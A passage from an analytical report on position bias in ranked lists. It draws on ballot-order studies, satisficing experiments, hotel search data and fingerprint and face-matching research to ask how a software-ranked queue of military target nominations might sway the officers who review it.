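The benefit also varied among candidates. Among non-incumbents, first place added 1.9 points to the vote share of non-white candidates and 1.2 points to that of white candidates. Freeder and colleagues inferred ethnicity from names using software, which will have misclassified some people. They suggest that first place helps most when a candidate would otherwise get little attention. However, Meredith and Salant found that incumbents, who are usually better known, gained more from first place than challengers did.

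The evidence is also mixed on whether distracted voters cause the effect. If they did, first place should matter more when a local contest shares a ballot with a national one, because many people who come to vote for president know little about the school board. Freeder and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.5 points in presidential elections and 1.1 points when local elections were held separately, but the difference could be due to chance. Meredith and Salant found no clear difference either. The contrast between famous candidates with party labels and everyone else is much better established than any ranking of local offices by the size of the effect.

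### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement among these studies is only a matter of arithmetic. In New York's 1998 primary for governor, the four ballot positions received 27.3, 24.0, 23.5 and 25.3 percent of the vote. The advantage of first place can be calculated in three ways:

First versus an equal share: 27.3 − 25.0 = 2.3 points

First versus the average of the others: 27.3 − 24.3 = 3.0 points

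First versus last: 27.3 − 25.3 = 2.0 points

With two candidates, the gap between first and last place is exactly twice the first-listed candidate's advantage over an equal share. The 2.7-point gap in Ohio's two-candidate races therefore corresponds to about 1.4 points on the scale that Koppell and Steen used. Their median of 3.6 points for local contests is more than twice that.

The largest well-known estimate comes from Darren Grant's study of the 2014 Texas primaries, where moving from last place to first on the ballot raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten percentage points in low-information races. Grant compared the two ends of the list, in primaries, for offices that few voters follow, and all three choices tend to produce a large estimate. They may not explain all of it, since New York's local primaries were also obscure but produced a smaller estimate. The Texas result is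 also less likely than Bush's nine points to be an accident of a single drawing, because each Texas county draws its own order.

Some researchers have found no consistent advantage to being listed first. In an overview of the research, the MIT Election Lab describes a study of California's 1998 general election in which some candidates lost votes when listed first, and candidates gained from being last as often as from being first. That fits Ho and Imai's finding that order has little effect on major-party candidates in general elections.

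Estimates also depend on whether researchers measure votes or victories. In the 29,076 California elections, a ballot-order advantage of less than two percentage points in vote share raised the chance of winning by about five points, because many local contests are close. Similarly, a small bias in a target queue could change many approvals if many nominations are borderline.

Pooling contests of different sizes can create an effect where none exists. In the raw California data, candidates in first place averaged 33 percent of the vote and everyone else averaged 22.9 percent, a gap of ten points. Most of it disappeared when Freeder and colleagues accounted for the number of candidates. Suppose that there are two contests, one with two candidates and one with ten, and that everyone in each contest gets an equal share:

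Average in first place: (50 + 10) / 2 = 30 percent

Average elsewhere: (50 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 14 percent

Order has no effect in either contest, but when the two are pooled, being listed first appears to add 16 points, because half of the candidates in the small contest are first, compared with a tenth in the large one. Pooling target lists of different lengths could produce the same error, because a commander with a fixed number of weapons will approve a larger share of a short list.

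### Ballots that ask for a ranking

Some elections ask voters to rank several candidates instead of choosing one. Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, showed real candidates in random order to 258 people in Oakland and 354 in Alaska before their 2022 elections. For each of 132 combinations of candidate and position, Atsusaka estimated the position's effect on the candidate's average rank and on whether people ranked the candidate at all. About 91 percent of the 264 estimates were not statistically significant, and the significant ones had almost no consistent pattern.

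The Oakland result is weak evidence against position bias. The ballot had ten candidates, so only about 26 people saw any given candidate in any given position. That is too few to reliably detect a shift of two or three percentage points, the size of many effects in real elections.

Atsusaka found signs that some people fill in the ballot grid to make a pattern rather than to show their preferences. A grid with four candidates has 24 possible patterns, such as a straight diagonal from the first name to the last. If everyone followed their preferences and the names were in random order, each pattern should appear about 4.2 percent of the time. The diagonal was much more common. About a third of the Alaskans also produced the same pattern in two questions, although only 3 percent or fewer had seen the candidates in the same order both times.

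Ballots from Alaska's actual 2022 Senate election give a rough estimate of how many voters rank candidates in the printed order, which forms a diagonal on the ballot. The state rotates names across its 40 house districts, so the ranking that matches the printed order changes from one district to the next. Atsusaka found that, among ballots ranking all four candidates, rankings were 0.6 to 3 percentage points more common where they matched the printed order. Some voters may have copied the order of the whole list, which a study of first choices alone would not fully capture.

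### From voters to reviewers

Random ballot order can change who wins, even though it has no connection to merit. So, as with search results, trust in whoever ranked the list can't be the only reason people favor the top. Officers reviewing targets may not show an effect of the same size, because their task differs from a voter's in several ways.

A voter usually chooses among rivals, so voting for one candidate means not voting for the others, whereas an officer who reviews nominations one at a time can approve all of them or none. About two-thirds of the California local contests that Meredith and Salant studied were somewhat closer to the officer's task, because they filled two or three seats and let people vote for several candidates. In their data, being listed first raised the chance of winning by 5.4 percentage points in these contests and by 3.5 points in single-seat contests. The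 multi-seat contests also had more candidates, which may explain the difference, but the advantage doesn't depend on voters having only one choice. The candidates were still rivals, because the number of seats was limited.

Voters also face no penalty for a careless choice. A single vote almost never decides an election, and nobody will ask a voter to justify picking the first name for county treasurer. An officer has a folder of evidence to read before approving a target, and may have to justify the approval. If information reduces position bias among officers, as it seems to among voters, position should matter more when a target's folder contains less evidence.

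Finally, a priority list is supposed to put the most deserving targets first, whereas a randomized ballot isn't meant to put the best candidate first. Voters can find meaning in the order anyway. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) examines 13 North Carolina judicial races in which the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties. In six of them, the parties' candidates appeared in the opposite order from the presidential race on the same ballot. Some voters apparently assumed that the order was the same. Arlotto and colleagues estimate that the reversal led 11.8 percent of Democratic partisan voters and 15.4 percent of Republican ones to vote for the other party's candidate. These estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for Democrats is 4 to 20 percent. But the effect disappeared in similar races with party labels.

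The mistakes hardly changed the average result, because North Carolina was almost evenly divided and errors by the two parties' voters canceled out. Arlotto and colleagues had to compare precincts with different political leanings to see that many people had voted for the wrong candidate.

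## Satisficing, time pressure and low information

How much an option gains from being listed first depends on how people search the list and how much they can tell about the options. Being listed first gained presidential candidates in Ohio almost no votes, but it raised the vote share of candidates for a school board by several percentage points. Position on search pages also mattered less when people could easily recognize the right result.

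### The first option that is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that people rarely have the information or computing power to compare all their options and pick the best, as economists had traditionally assumed they do. They often look at options one after another and take the first that meets their standard, which researchers now call satisficing. For example, someone selling a house who has to answer each offer before the next one arrives can set a minimum price and accept the first offer that reaches it. Simon pointed out that nobody can predict which acceptable option a person will take without knowing the order in which they look at the options, and a ranked list supplies that order.

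A small model shows what follows. Suppose that a long list is in random order, with merit spread evenly from 0 to 1. A person reads from the top and takes the first item whose merit is above a threshold, t. Each item passes with probability 1 − t, and the person reaches the kth item only if all the earlier ones failed:

P(picks item k) = tᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − t)

| Threshold | Picks first item | Picks second | Picks third | Average number examined | Average merit of the pick |
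|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 16% | 13% | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 2 | 0.75 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the first item's share from 20 to 50 percent, although no item's merit has changed. This model is the cascade model of web search with every item equally likely to satisfy the reader.

### Experiments that record the search

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) recorded how people search a list as well as what they choose. They gave students at New York University lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. Students could change their selection at any time, and they received the amount they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. This gave students a reason to select a better amount as soon as they found one, so their successive selections recorded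 the search.

Of the 76 students, 68 switched to larger amounts far more consistently than chance would produce, which fits a search that takes one item at a time. A fixed threshold correctly described whether students stopped or went on in about 86 percent of cases with simple sums and 78 percent with complicated ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Students settled for less when the sums were harder. In lists of ten, the estimated threshold was $9.54 for sums with three operations and $6.36 for sums with seven. Given how the amounts were generated, about 9 percent of them would pass the higher threshold and 20 percent the lower one. In the model, t fell from 0.91 to 0.80, which would roughly double the first item's share. Longer lists had the opposite effect. With 40 simple sums, the threshold rose to $15.54, which only about 2 percent of amounts would reach, so a long list doesn't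 by itself make people settle sooner.

About half the students searched from top to bottom, and they missed the best amount more often when it was low on the screen. With complicated sums, even these students seem to have skipped some items. In another version, which mixed easy and hard sums in one list, students tended to look at the easy ones first. An officer might likewise open the shortest folders first, and would then partly determine the order of review.

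Caplin and colleagues also tested the effect of a deadline on groups of students who were paid for their final choice. With a two-minute limit, students missed the best amount in 39.5 percent of rounds, compared with 33.7 percent without the limit.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) set a much tighter limit in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*. They gave 41 hungry Caltech students three seconds to choose a snack from pictures of 4, 9 or 16, and tracked their eye movements. The students saw 83 percent of the snacks in sets of four but only 34.5 percent in sets of 16. With 16 snacks they still took only about two seconds on average, perhaps because missing the deadline could cost them $3. A penalty for missing a deadline may therefore lead people to stop searching before time runs out.

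These students' chance of stopping rose gradually, both with time and with the value of the best snack so far, and even a favorite snack ended the search no more than about half the time. A fixed threshold didn't describe them well, because they would then have stopped as soon as they saw a snack that passed it. The two experiments may disagree because judging a familiar snack takes only a third of a second, while working out another long sum takes much longer.

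Position also affected choices here, although the computer placed the snacks at random. In the grid of nine, students nearly always looked first at the center, where they had to fix their eyes beforehand, and they chose the center snack almost 60 percent more often than snacks elsewhere. People favor items in the place where they start looking, which on a map or a video feed may not be the top.

### Three ways the advantage grows

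Time pressure and limited information can increase the first item's advantage because people may examine fewer items, examine each one less carefully, or rely more on the list's order.

The snack experiment shows the first two together. As the sets grew from 4 to 16 snacks, the share that students saw fell by more than half, and the average look shortened from 373 to 310 milliseconds. People in Guan and Cutrell's search experiment also looked more briefly at the best result when it was lower on the page. People who look only briefly can miss a detail that makes an item good or one that should rule it out.

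The search experiment also helps separate attention from reliance on order. With the best result in fourth place, people were more likely to look at it when they wanted a piece of information than when they wanted a particular website (89 percent, compared with 72), but they clicked it less than half as often. Looking times fell with position at the same rate in both tasks, so a shortage of attention can't explain the difference. Reliance on the ranking is a likelier explanation.

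A reviewer who combines a folder with the rank can be described by a weighted average:

estimated merit = w × (merit suggested by the folder) + (1 − w) × (merit expected at that rank)

The weight w is close to 1 when the folder is full and close to 0 when it is thin. Suppose two folders each suggest a merit of 70 out of 100, and the reviewer expects 80 at the top of the list and 50 near the bottom. The reviewer approves anything above 65.

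Full folders (w = 0.8): 72 at the top, 66 near the bottom

Thin folders (w = 0.3): 77 at the top, 56 near the bottom

The reviewer approves both nominations when the folders contain plenty of evidence, but only the top one when they contain little, even after reading every word of both. More time would help this reviewer only if it led to more evidence.

### Options ordered or recommended by AI

Recent experiments with AI suggest that effort, like a deadline, can make people stop searching early. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), 362 people in New York and New Jersey chose a live event from a catalog of about 4,000, with a chance of winning a ticket. They used either ordinary filters or an AI chat that returned a list of matching events. There was no time limit, but 62.8 percent of chat users chose one of the first ten events they saw, compared with 49.0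 percent of filter users.

Chat users spent about 37 percent of the session writing requests and waiting for answers, compared with less than 3 percent for filter users. Within the chat group, each extra minute of writing and waiting was associated with a ten-point higher chance of choosing from the first ten, but time spent inspecting the results had no significant association with that choice. Allu and Kagan conclude that people reached the list with less patience left, though they accept that some may have stopped early because nothing better lay further down. Chat users also had better reason to choose near the top, because the chat put the closest matches first and capped how many it returned, while the filter listed events by date.

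People who chose an event from the first ten valued it about $4 less, on average, than people who chose one further down the list. The gap appeared only among people who never named a particular event, artist or team. For a request like "something fun this weekend," how closely an event matches the wording is a poor guide to whether a person will enjoy it. A vague request to software for "high-value targets" could produce an equally uninformative order.

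Other experiments have studied AI recommendations instead of ranked lists. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes than people without them, which corresponds to a lower t. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly, so an army that monitored only accuracy could miss the shift. A design built around hypotheses didn't significantly lower people's threshold. They took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision with that design and 28.9 seconds with recommendations.

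Time pressure has had mixed effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI-assisted pathology, found that time pressure did not significantly increase how often people followed wrong advice, but their performance suffered more when they did. AI help also seemed to reduce the overall decline in performance that time pressure caused. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two earlier studies in which hurried people tended to stick to the AI's advice if they saw it first, and to their own decision if they had made one before seeing the advice. A ranked queue shows the machine's assessment before an officer opens the folder, so time pressure would probably make officers more likely to stick to it.

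### When later items gain

Items at the end of a list sometimes have an advantage, and one reason is memory. In a study by Reutskaja and colleagues, students chose the best snack 83 percent of the time when it was the last one they saw before they finished searching. They chose it only 37.6 percent of the time when they had seen it four looks earlier, perhaps because they had forgotten where it was.

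Falling standards can have the same effect. Simon expected people to raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are scarce. If a person's threshold drops from 0.9 for the first item to 0.7 for the second and 0.4 for the third, the chances of picking each are:

First: 0.1

Second: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

Third: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.38

A forced choice also favors the last item if people can't return to earlier items. Someone who applies a threshold of 0.8 to the first four items, but must take the fifth if all four fail, picks the fifth 41 percent of the time and the first only 20 percent.

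In most real lists people can go back to earlier options, which may be why full reversals are less common than a partial recovery at the end. In the California local elections that Meredith and Salant studied, candidates listed last won 49.0 percent of the time and those listed in the middle won 47.7 percent, but both did worse than candidates listed first.

### Quotas and time limits in target review

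Satisficing creates an order effect because the person stops after making one choice. An officer who reviews every nomination against a fixed threshold doesn't stop, so the same nominations pass in any order. This holds even if the threshold is as low as 0.05, as it might have been for the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name.

A quota or a time limit brings back the order effect. Suppose 200 nominations arrive in random order, with merit again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows the average number of approvals from each half of the list.

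| Instruction | Threshold | Approved from first 100 | Approved from last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Find fifty today, then stop | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| Find fifty today, then stop | 0.75 | 25 | 25 |
| Work for eight hours, four minutes each | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Find at least fifty, with standards falling halfway | 0.9, then 0.6 | 10 | 40 |

With a threshold of 0.5, reviewers fill the quota about halfway down the list and never reach the rest. Reversing the list would move all 50 approvals to the other half. A stricter threshold of 0.75 removes this effect, because only about 50 nominations in the list pass and reviewers have to read nearly all of it to find them. A threshold of 0.05 makes the effect worse, because reviewers would fill the quota after about 53 nominations. Careless review and a quota are therefore more harmful together than either is alone, although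 an accurate ranking would limit the damage.

In the eight-hour shift, reviewers have time for 120 of the 200 nominations at four minutes each, so they approve 50 from the first half and 10 of the 20 they reach in the second. They could review all 200 by spending 2.4 minutes on each, but they would learn less from each folder and might rely more on its rank.

The last row shows how a quota can favor the end of the list. Strict reviewers have approved only 10 nominations by the halfway point, so they lower their standard to find the other 40. In the afternoon, they approve a nomination with a merit of 0.7 that they would have rejected in the morning.

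How a quota changes the importance of list order thus depends on whether reviewers stop when they meet it. The Israeli official who complained of being judged by the number of targets generated described pressure to produce more targets, with no stated stopping point. Such pressure would push reviewers to lower their standards throughout the list, and order would matter only if they also ran short of time or changed their standards along the way.

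Elections for several seats test this reasoning, because each voter has a fixed number of votes. A satisficing voter who leaves some votes unused must have considered every candidate, so order can't have affected that ballot. Voters who know they have at least two votes can't run out before reaching the second candidate. The first two candidates listed should therefore do equally well. But in 3,402 California contests with at least two winners and two losers, Meredith and Salant found that candidates listed first won 52.3 percent of the time and those listed second won 45.4 percent of the time.

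Some voters may have believed they had only one vote. If all voters did, a threshold of about 0.74 would produce the gap of 6.9 points between the first and second ballot positions, but it would also produce a gap of about 5 points between the second and third, where the actual gap was about 1.4. Meredith and Salant conclude that a fixed threshold can't fully explain the results, and suggest that voters may think harder about the names they read first. If officers do the same, an army could drop its quotas, allow time for every folder and still find that the top nomination had an advantage.

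## From choosing one item to approving each item in turn

A web searcher clicks one or two results and ignores the rest, while an officer reviewing nominations is supposed to decide on every one. Most of the evidence for position bias comes from people choosing items from a list. The steering view and the individual-review view differ mainly on whether this evidence applies to people who approve items one at a time.

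Unlike someone choosing one search result, reviewers of a target queue may have to open every item and record the reasons for their decisions. They can approve as many nominations as they like or reject them all, so finding a good one at the top doesn't end the search. Their mistakes can kill people, whereas choosing the wrong search result wastes a few seconds.

All of these changes should weaken position bias, but some do less than they seem to. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) warns in a review of fingerprint evidence that people have little insight into what has influenced their judgments. An officer who approved a nomination partly because it came first would probably cite the intelligence in the folder as the reason, and believe it.

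When mistakes have serious consequences, people mainly guard against the ones they expect to be blamed for. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe a culture of blame among fingerprint examiners, who could lose their certification or job over an error. They cite a study in which examiners wrongly matched two prints 0.1 percent of the time and wrongly failed to match them 7.5 percent of the time. Fear of incriminating an innocent person may explain part of that difference.

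### What remains when reviewers open everything

In the trust-bias model of web search, the chance that someone clicks an item is the chance that they examine it (θ) times the chance that they click it once they have examined it. Approvals can be modeled the same way. If an army makes its reviewers examine every item, θ is 1 at every rank, and only the chance that they approve an item after examining it can still vary.

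The earlier example of this model gave two examined items of equal merit a 0.58 chance of a click at the top and a 0.43 chance lower down. If the items are nominations, and reviewers examine the lower one only half the time, the chances of approval are:

Top: 1 × 0.58 = 0.58

Near the bottom: 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.215

If a rule requires reviewers to examine both nominations, the lower one's chance of approval doubles to 0.43, and the top one's lead falls from 36.5 percentage points to 15. The remaining 15 points are trust bias. In this example they come entirely from wrong approvals, because reviewers approve every deserving nomination they examine, whatever its position.

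Requiring reviewers to examine every item can't remove trust bias, which affects how people judge an item after they look at it. The evidence for this model comes from clicks, though. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) reports that a model with trust bias described behavior better than one without it when people searched their own stored files and emails. If trained reviewers are equally accurate at every rank, position bias disappears once they examine everything.

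This treats examination as all or nothing, but a reviewer can open a folder and close it again after 20 seconds. Let γ be the chance that a nomination deserves approval, and d the chance that a reviewer looks deeply enough to judge it correctly. Otherwise the reviewer goes by habit and approves with probability a:

P(approved at rank k) = dₖ × γ + (1 − dₖ) × a

Suppose that at both the top and the bottom of the list, 60 percent of nominations deserve approval. Reviewers open every folder, but they closely examine 80 percent of those at the top and 30 percent of those near the bottom.

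| Habit after a short look | Approved per 100 (top, bottom) | Wrongly approved (top, bottom) | Wrongly rejected (top, bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 20 percent | 52, 32 | 2, 6 | 10, 34 |
| Approve 90 percent | 66, 81 | 7, 25 | 1, 4 |
| Approve 90 percent at the top, 20 percent at the bottom | 66, 32 | 7, 6 | 1, 34 |

In all three rows, a log would show that reviewers opened every folder at both the top and the bottom of the list. In the first row, no reviewer trusts the ranking, but the top still gets 20 more approvals than the bottom because hurried reviewers tend to say no. In the second row, hurried reviewers tend to say yes, so the bottom gets more approvals than the top, and nearly a third of those approvals are mistakes. Reviewers trust the order only in the last row, where their tendency to say yes or no depends on rank.

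Part of the examination effect can therefore survive a rule that reviewers must open everything, and it doesn't always favor the top.

### Opening a hotel and booking it

The best evidence that position can stop mattering once people open an item comes from the travel site Expedia. Over eight months in 2012 and 2013, it showed some customers hotels in its usual order and others in random order. Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2016) analyzed 166,036 of these searches, about 31 percent of them in random order. A typical page listed 27 hotels with their prices, star ratings and review scores. Customers could open any hotel to see pictures and guest reviews, then book it or go back.

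In the random lists, good hotels were as likely to be at the bottom as at the top, but people still opened the top ones far more often. With the hotels' features held constant, people were 6.2 percentage points more likely to open a hotel in the first five places than one in 21st place or lower. That is a large difference, because on average they opened only about 4 percent of the hotels they saw.

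Once people had opened a hotel's page, its position in the list made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. They booked about 6.7 percent of the hotels they opened. The estimated advantage of the top five positions was 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so any real advantage was probably less than a tenth of the booking rate. Hotels higher in the list got more bookings overall, but only because more people opened them.

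When Expedia used its own ranking, people who opened a higher-ranked hotel's page were also more likely to book that hotel. Ursu attributes this to the ranking placing better hotels at the top. An analyst with only those data could easily have concluded that position kept influencing people after they opened a hotel's page.

Ursu also tested why people opened the top hotels. Expedia often placed an ad for an unnamed, discounted hotel in the fifth, 11th, 17th and 23rd places. The ad moved the hotels beneath it down one display position without changing their priority rank. People opened a hotel less often when an ad had pushed it down. Ursu concludes that this was because lower places take more effort to reach, not because people expect the hotels there to be worse. The ad may also have drawn attention away from the hotels below it. The effect of position was small in money terms, averaging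 $1.92 a place in the version that a marketing journal published in 2018, also called *The Power of Rankings*.

This supports the individual-review view, since it suggests that an army could remove most position bias by making sure that officers open every folder. But the hotel customers had a less demanding task, because none of them had to judge all 27 hotels. The data include only searches in which the customer opened at least one hotel, and in 93 percent of those the customer opened exactly one.

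The customers also chose which hotels to open, and that could hide a bias. Someone who scrolls to the 25th hotel and opens it has probably seen something appealing in the listing. Suppose that, for that reason, people would book 7 percent of the hotels they open lower down and only 6 percent of those they open at the top. If trust in the order then added one percentage point at the top, both rates would be 7 percent and trust would seem to have no effect. Ursu adjusted for price, stars, reviews and location, which reduces this problem, but no data set records everything that appeals to a particular traveler.

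### Fingerprint lists with the match moved

Police forces use automated fingerprint identification systems (AFIS), which compare a print from a crime scene with a database and return a ranked list of the most similar prints. An expert examiner compares these with the crime-scene print and can declare a match, rule a candidate out or call the comparison inconclusive.

For *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues gave 23 examiners altered lists as part of their normal casework. The examiners received 3,680 lists with 55,200 comparisons in total, or 160 lists of 15 prints per examiner. In an earlier report on the research, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information* (2011), Dror and Wertheim explain that some lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, near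 the bottom or at the bottom.

The matching print's position in the list affected how often the examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. False matches were more likely at the top of the list, and they occurred even when the true match was further down. The similarity score the system gave the matching print had no effect.

These were professionals judging evidence as part of their routine casework, so they had less reason to take extra care than they would have had in a laboratory. This is the closest thing the steering view has to direct evidence that position can affect approvals as well as clicks.

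The finding about false matches is less secure than the one about missed matches. In an ordinary AFIS list, the wrong print nearest the top is also the most similar to the crime-scene print. Dror and colleagues describe moving the match, but a later summary in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes randomizing the whole list. If the other prints stayed in the system's order, examiners may have chosen wrong prints at the top partly because those prints looked more like a match. This can't explain the missed matches, because the researchers chose each match's position.

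False matches could also cluster at the top because a crime-scene print comes from only one finger, so an examiner who finds the match can stop. Suppose the match is equally often in first, second, 14th or 15th place, and examiners read downward and stop when they find it. On three lists out of four, the examiner sees a wrong print in first place and could falsely match it. The examiner sees a wrong print in eighth place on only two, having already stopped at the match on the others. False matches would then be one and a half times as common in first place as in eighth, even if examiners put no trust in the order. Again, this explains little about the missed matches, since an examiner would stop too early only after making a false match, which is rare.

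It is less clear why the scores had no effect. If examiners deferred to the machine's opinion, a high score should have persuaded them too. Perhaps they instead compared the top prints more thoroughly. Stewart and Kukucka report that examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. Or perhaps examiners had learned to infer the machine's opinion from the order and didn't need the score. In either case, an agency that hid the scores but kept the order would have left the more influential signal on the screen. According to Gibb and Riemen, the Dutch police have considered both removing the scores and shuffling the list.

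Examiners have good reason to expect the match at the top. AAAS describes a 2010 test in which the best system ranked the right print first in 66.7 percent of 1,114 searches. If the remaining matches were spread evenly over the other 14 places on a list of 15, each place would hold the match about 2.4 percent of the time, so the first print would be 28 times as likely to be the match as any other. Gibb and Riemen warn that if a system puts 95 percent of matches first, examiners might pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. The same calculation gives a ratio of 266 for such a system.

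An examiner who relies on the order will therefore usually be right in ordinary casework, and the experiment caused more errors than normal lists would because it moved matches to unlikely positions. But when the system does rank the true match low, the examiner can find it only by taking a second careful look, which experience has given them little reason to do.

### Impressions and decisions

A rank can also make an item seem more convincing without changing what people decide. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 American adults, recruited online, to compare a photo of a robber with three faces that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. None of the three was the robber. The faces appeared in random order, but the first always had a confidence score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84.

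People rated how much each face resembled the robber on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.21 for the first face, 3.58 for the second and 3.20 for the third, although the order was random. But when they had to say which man, if any, was the robber, they chose each position about equally often. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5 percent chose the first face, 31.8 percent the second and 33.6 percent the third.

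Since the highest score always came first, the experiment can't show whether the scores or the positions changed the ratings. This matters less for the decisions, because scores and positions together seem to have had little influence on them. But with 110 people, the margin of error on each share is about nine percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the first place. Many participants also did badly on a later memory check that included a question about the scores, so they may not have noticed the scores enough to rely on them.

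In a second task, the program supplied a detail about each man's past. Participants who picked someone chose the man with similar earlier convictions 51.2 percent of the time, about twice as often as either of the others. The details were again randomly assigned to the faces. This task used the faces of Black men and the score task used those of white men, so the tasks differed in more than the type of information. Still, a target folder contains plenty of narrative, and a story that fits may sway a reviewer more than a number does.

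The experiment also shows that letting people reject every option can help very little. Only about a quarter of participants in the score task correctly said that none of the three men was the robber.

In other research on faces, people judged one item at a time, with no list. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, showed people pairs of photos with a machine's verdict on whether both were of the same person. Accurate verdicts improved people's decisions, but in all five experiments people with the machine's help did worse than the machine would have done alone. They overruled many of its correct verdicts and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that people otherwise judged correctly more than 89 percent of the time.

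Everyone in those experiments looked at every pair, so θ was 1, yet the machine's verdict still influenced their judgments. A place near the top of a queue is a vaguer signal than a verdict of "same" or "different," and may influence people less. But the experiments make it hard to argue that people who have looked at the evidence will judge it independently of the machine.

### Why hotels and fingerprints may differ

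The most obvious difference between the two cases is how hard an item is to judge once opened. A hotel's page shows pictures and reviews, and travelers know what they like, but a crime-scene print is often partial or smeared. For one experiment in *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021) picked seven pairs of prints on which every examiner in earlier studies had agreed. After 25 to 34 more examiners had judged each pair, only one pair still had a unanimous verdict.

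AAAS says that irrelevant information sways people most when the evidence is ambiguous and they have no objective standard. In an experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. But people also often let the machine's errors stand on easy pairs of faces, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

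Examiners may also have trusted the fingerprint lists more than travelers trusted the hotel lists. A traveler who sees an expensive two-star hotel in first place and a cheap, well-reviewed one in ninth may suspect that the order means little, but an examiner whose list has the match in 14th place sees nothing odd until finding it. If travelers did trust their lists less, Expedia's random lists showed the effect of search effort but removed the trust people would have had in a sensible order. The lack of an effect on bookings is then weaker evidence about a list that officers have reason to trust.

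The remaining factor is time. The effect of position on the fingerprint examiners was strongest in short comparisons, as the model of depth predicts. Busey and colleagues tracked the eyes of 121 examiners through 1,444 difficult comparisons and found that missed matches were associated with shorter comparisons, fewer areas viewed and fewer attempts to line up features. The examiners saw one pair at a time, so the study doesn't measure the effect of position, but it shows that a person can open an item and look at it without examining it in any useful sense.

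More time might not fix the problem, because the examiners chose how long to look. An examiner who trusts the order may doubt that the 14th print will match and so give it only a few seconds. Some missed matches in Busey and colleagues' study may also have come from examiners who saw the right features but wanted more of them before declaring a match.

A long look can also make a false match more convincing. In 2004, three FBI examiners and an independent one linked a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI examiners had noticed as many as ten unusually similar points and then began to "find" further ones that weren't there. The error shows that close study by several experts can deepen a mistaken first impression. A high rank could create such an impression,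 though this case isn't itself evidence of position bias.

### How close each case comes to target review

| | Hotels | Fingerprints | Faces, score task | Target queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Travelers | Working examiners | Adults recruited online | Trained officers |
| What they look at | Usually one hotel | Up to 15 candidates | All three faces | Every nomination, in principle |
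| How many can be right | Several | One at most | One at most | Any number |
| Effect of position after opening | None detected | On missed matches, and probably on false ones | On ratings but not choices, with scores mixed in | Not measured |

The fingerprint lists are the closest comparison to target queues because fingerprint examiners, like targeting officers, are trained people who check a machine's suggestions against incomplete evidence, and their mistakes can ruin lives. According to AAAS, AFIS searches for similar prints but isn't designed to determine whether two prints came from the same finger. Similarly, ranking targets by value doesn't determine whether a target is lawful.

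But fingerprint candidates, unlike most nominations, are mutually exclusive. If the first print is the match, the other 14 are wrong, so a system that often ranks the match first gives examiners a strong reason to doubt the rest. In a target queue, a lawful target in first place is no evidence against the nomination in 15th. Even officers who trust the order completely might expect 90 percent of nominations to be valid at the top and 60 percent near the bottom, a far smaller difference than the 66.7 and 2.4 percent for fingerprints. Any effect of such expectations should therefore be weaker in a target queue.

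Reviewers' habits may differ too. Fingerprint examiners learn to fear a false match, so a rushed examiner tends to miss a true match instead. An officer whose superiors count approved targets may lean toward approval. Shallow reviews near the bottom of the list would then produce extra approvals, which could cancel out an advantage at the top. The approval rate might look the same at every rank even if reviewers made far more mistakes at one end of the list than at the other.

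## When review capacity runs out before the list does

Rank can decide which nominations go forward even when reviewers judge every folder by the same standard, because they may run out of time before they run out of folders. Suppose that software ranks 600 nominations a day for three analysts, who each work eight hours and spend six minutes on a nomination:

3 × 8 × 60 / 6 = 240 reviews

The analysts start at the top and approve 80 percent of the nominations they review, regardless of rank. They approve 192, all from the top 40 percent of the list. The nomination in 241st place has no chance of approval because the analysts don't reach it, even if it is almost identical to the one in 240th place, which has an 80 percent chance.

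The place where the analysts stop is a cutoff, a rank or score below which nobody reviews or acts on an item. It moves with staffing and speed:

| Analysts | Minutes per nomination | Reviews | Share of list reviewed | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 120 | 20% | 96 |
| 3 | 6 | 240 | 40% | 192 |
| 3 | 3 | 480 | 80% | 384 |
| 6 | 6 | 480 | 80% | 384 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 600 | 100% | 480 |
| 8 | 6 | 600 | 100% | 480 |

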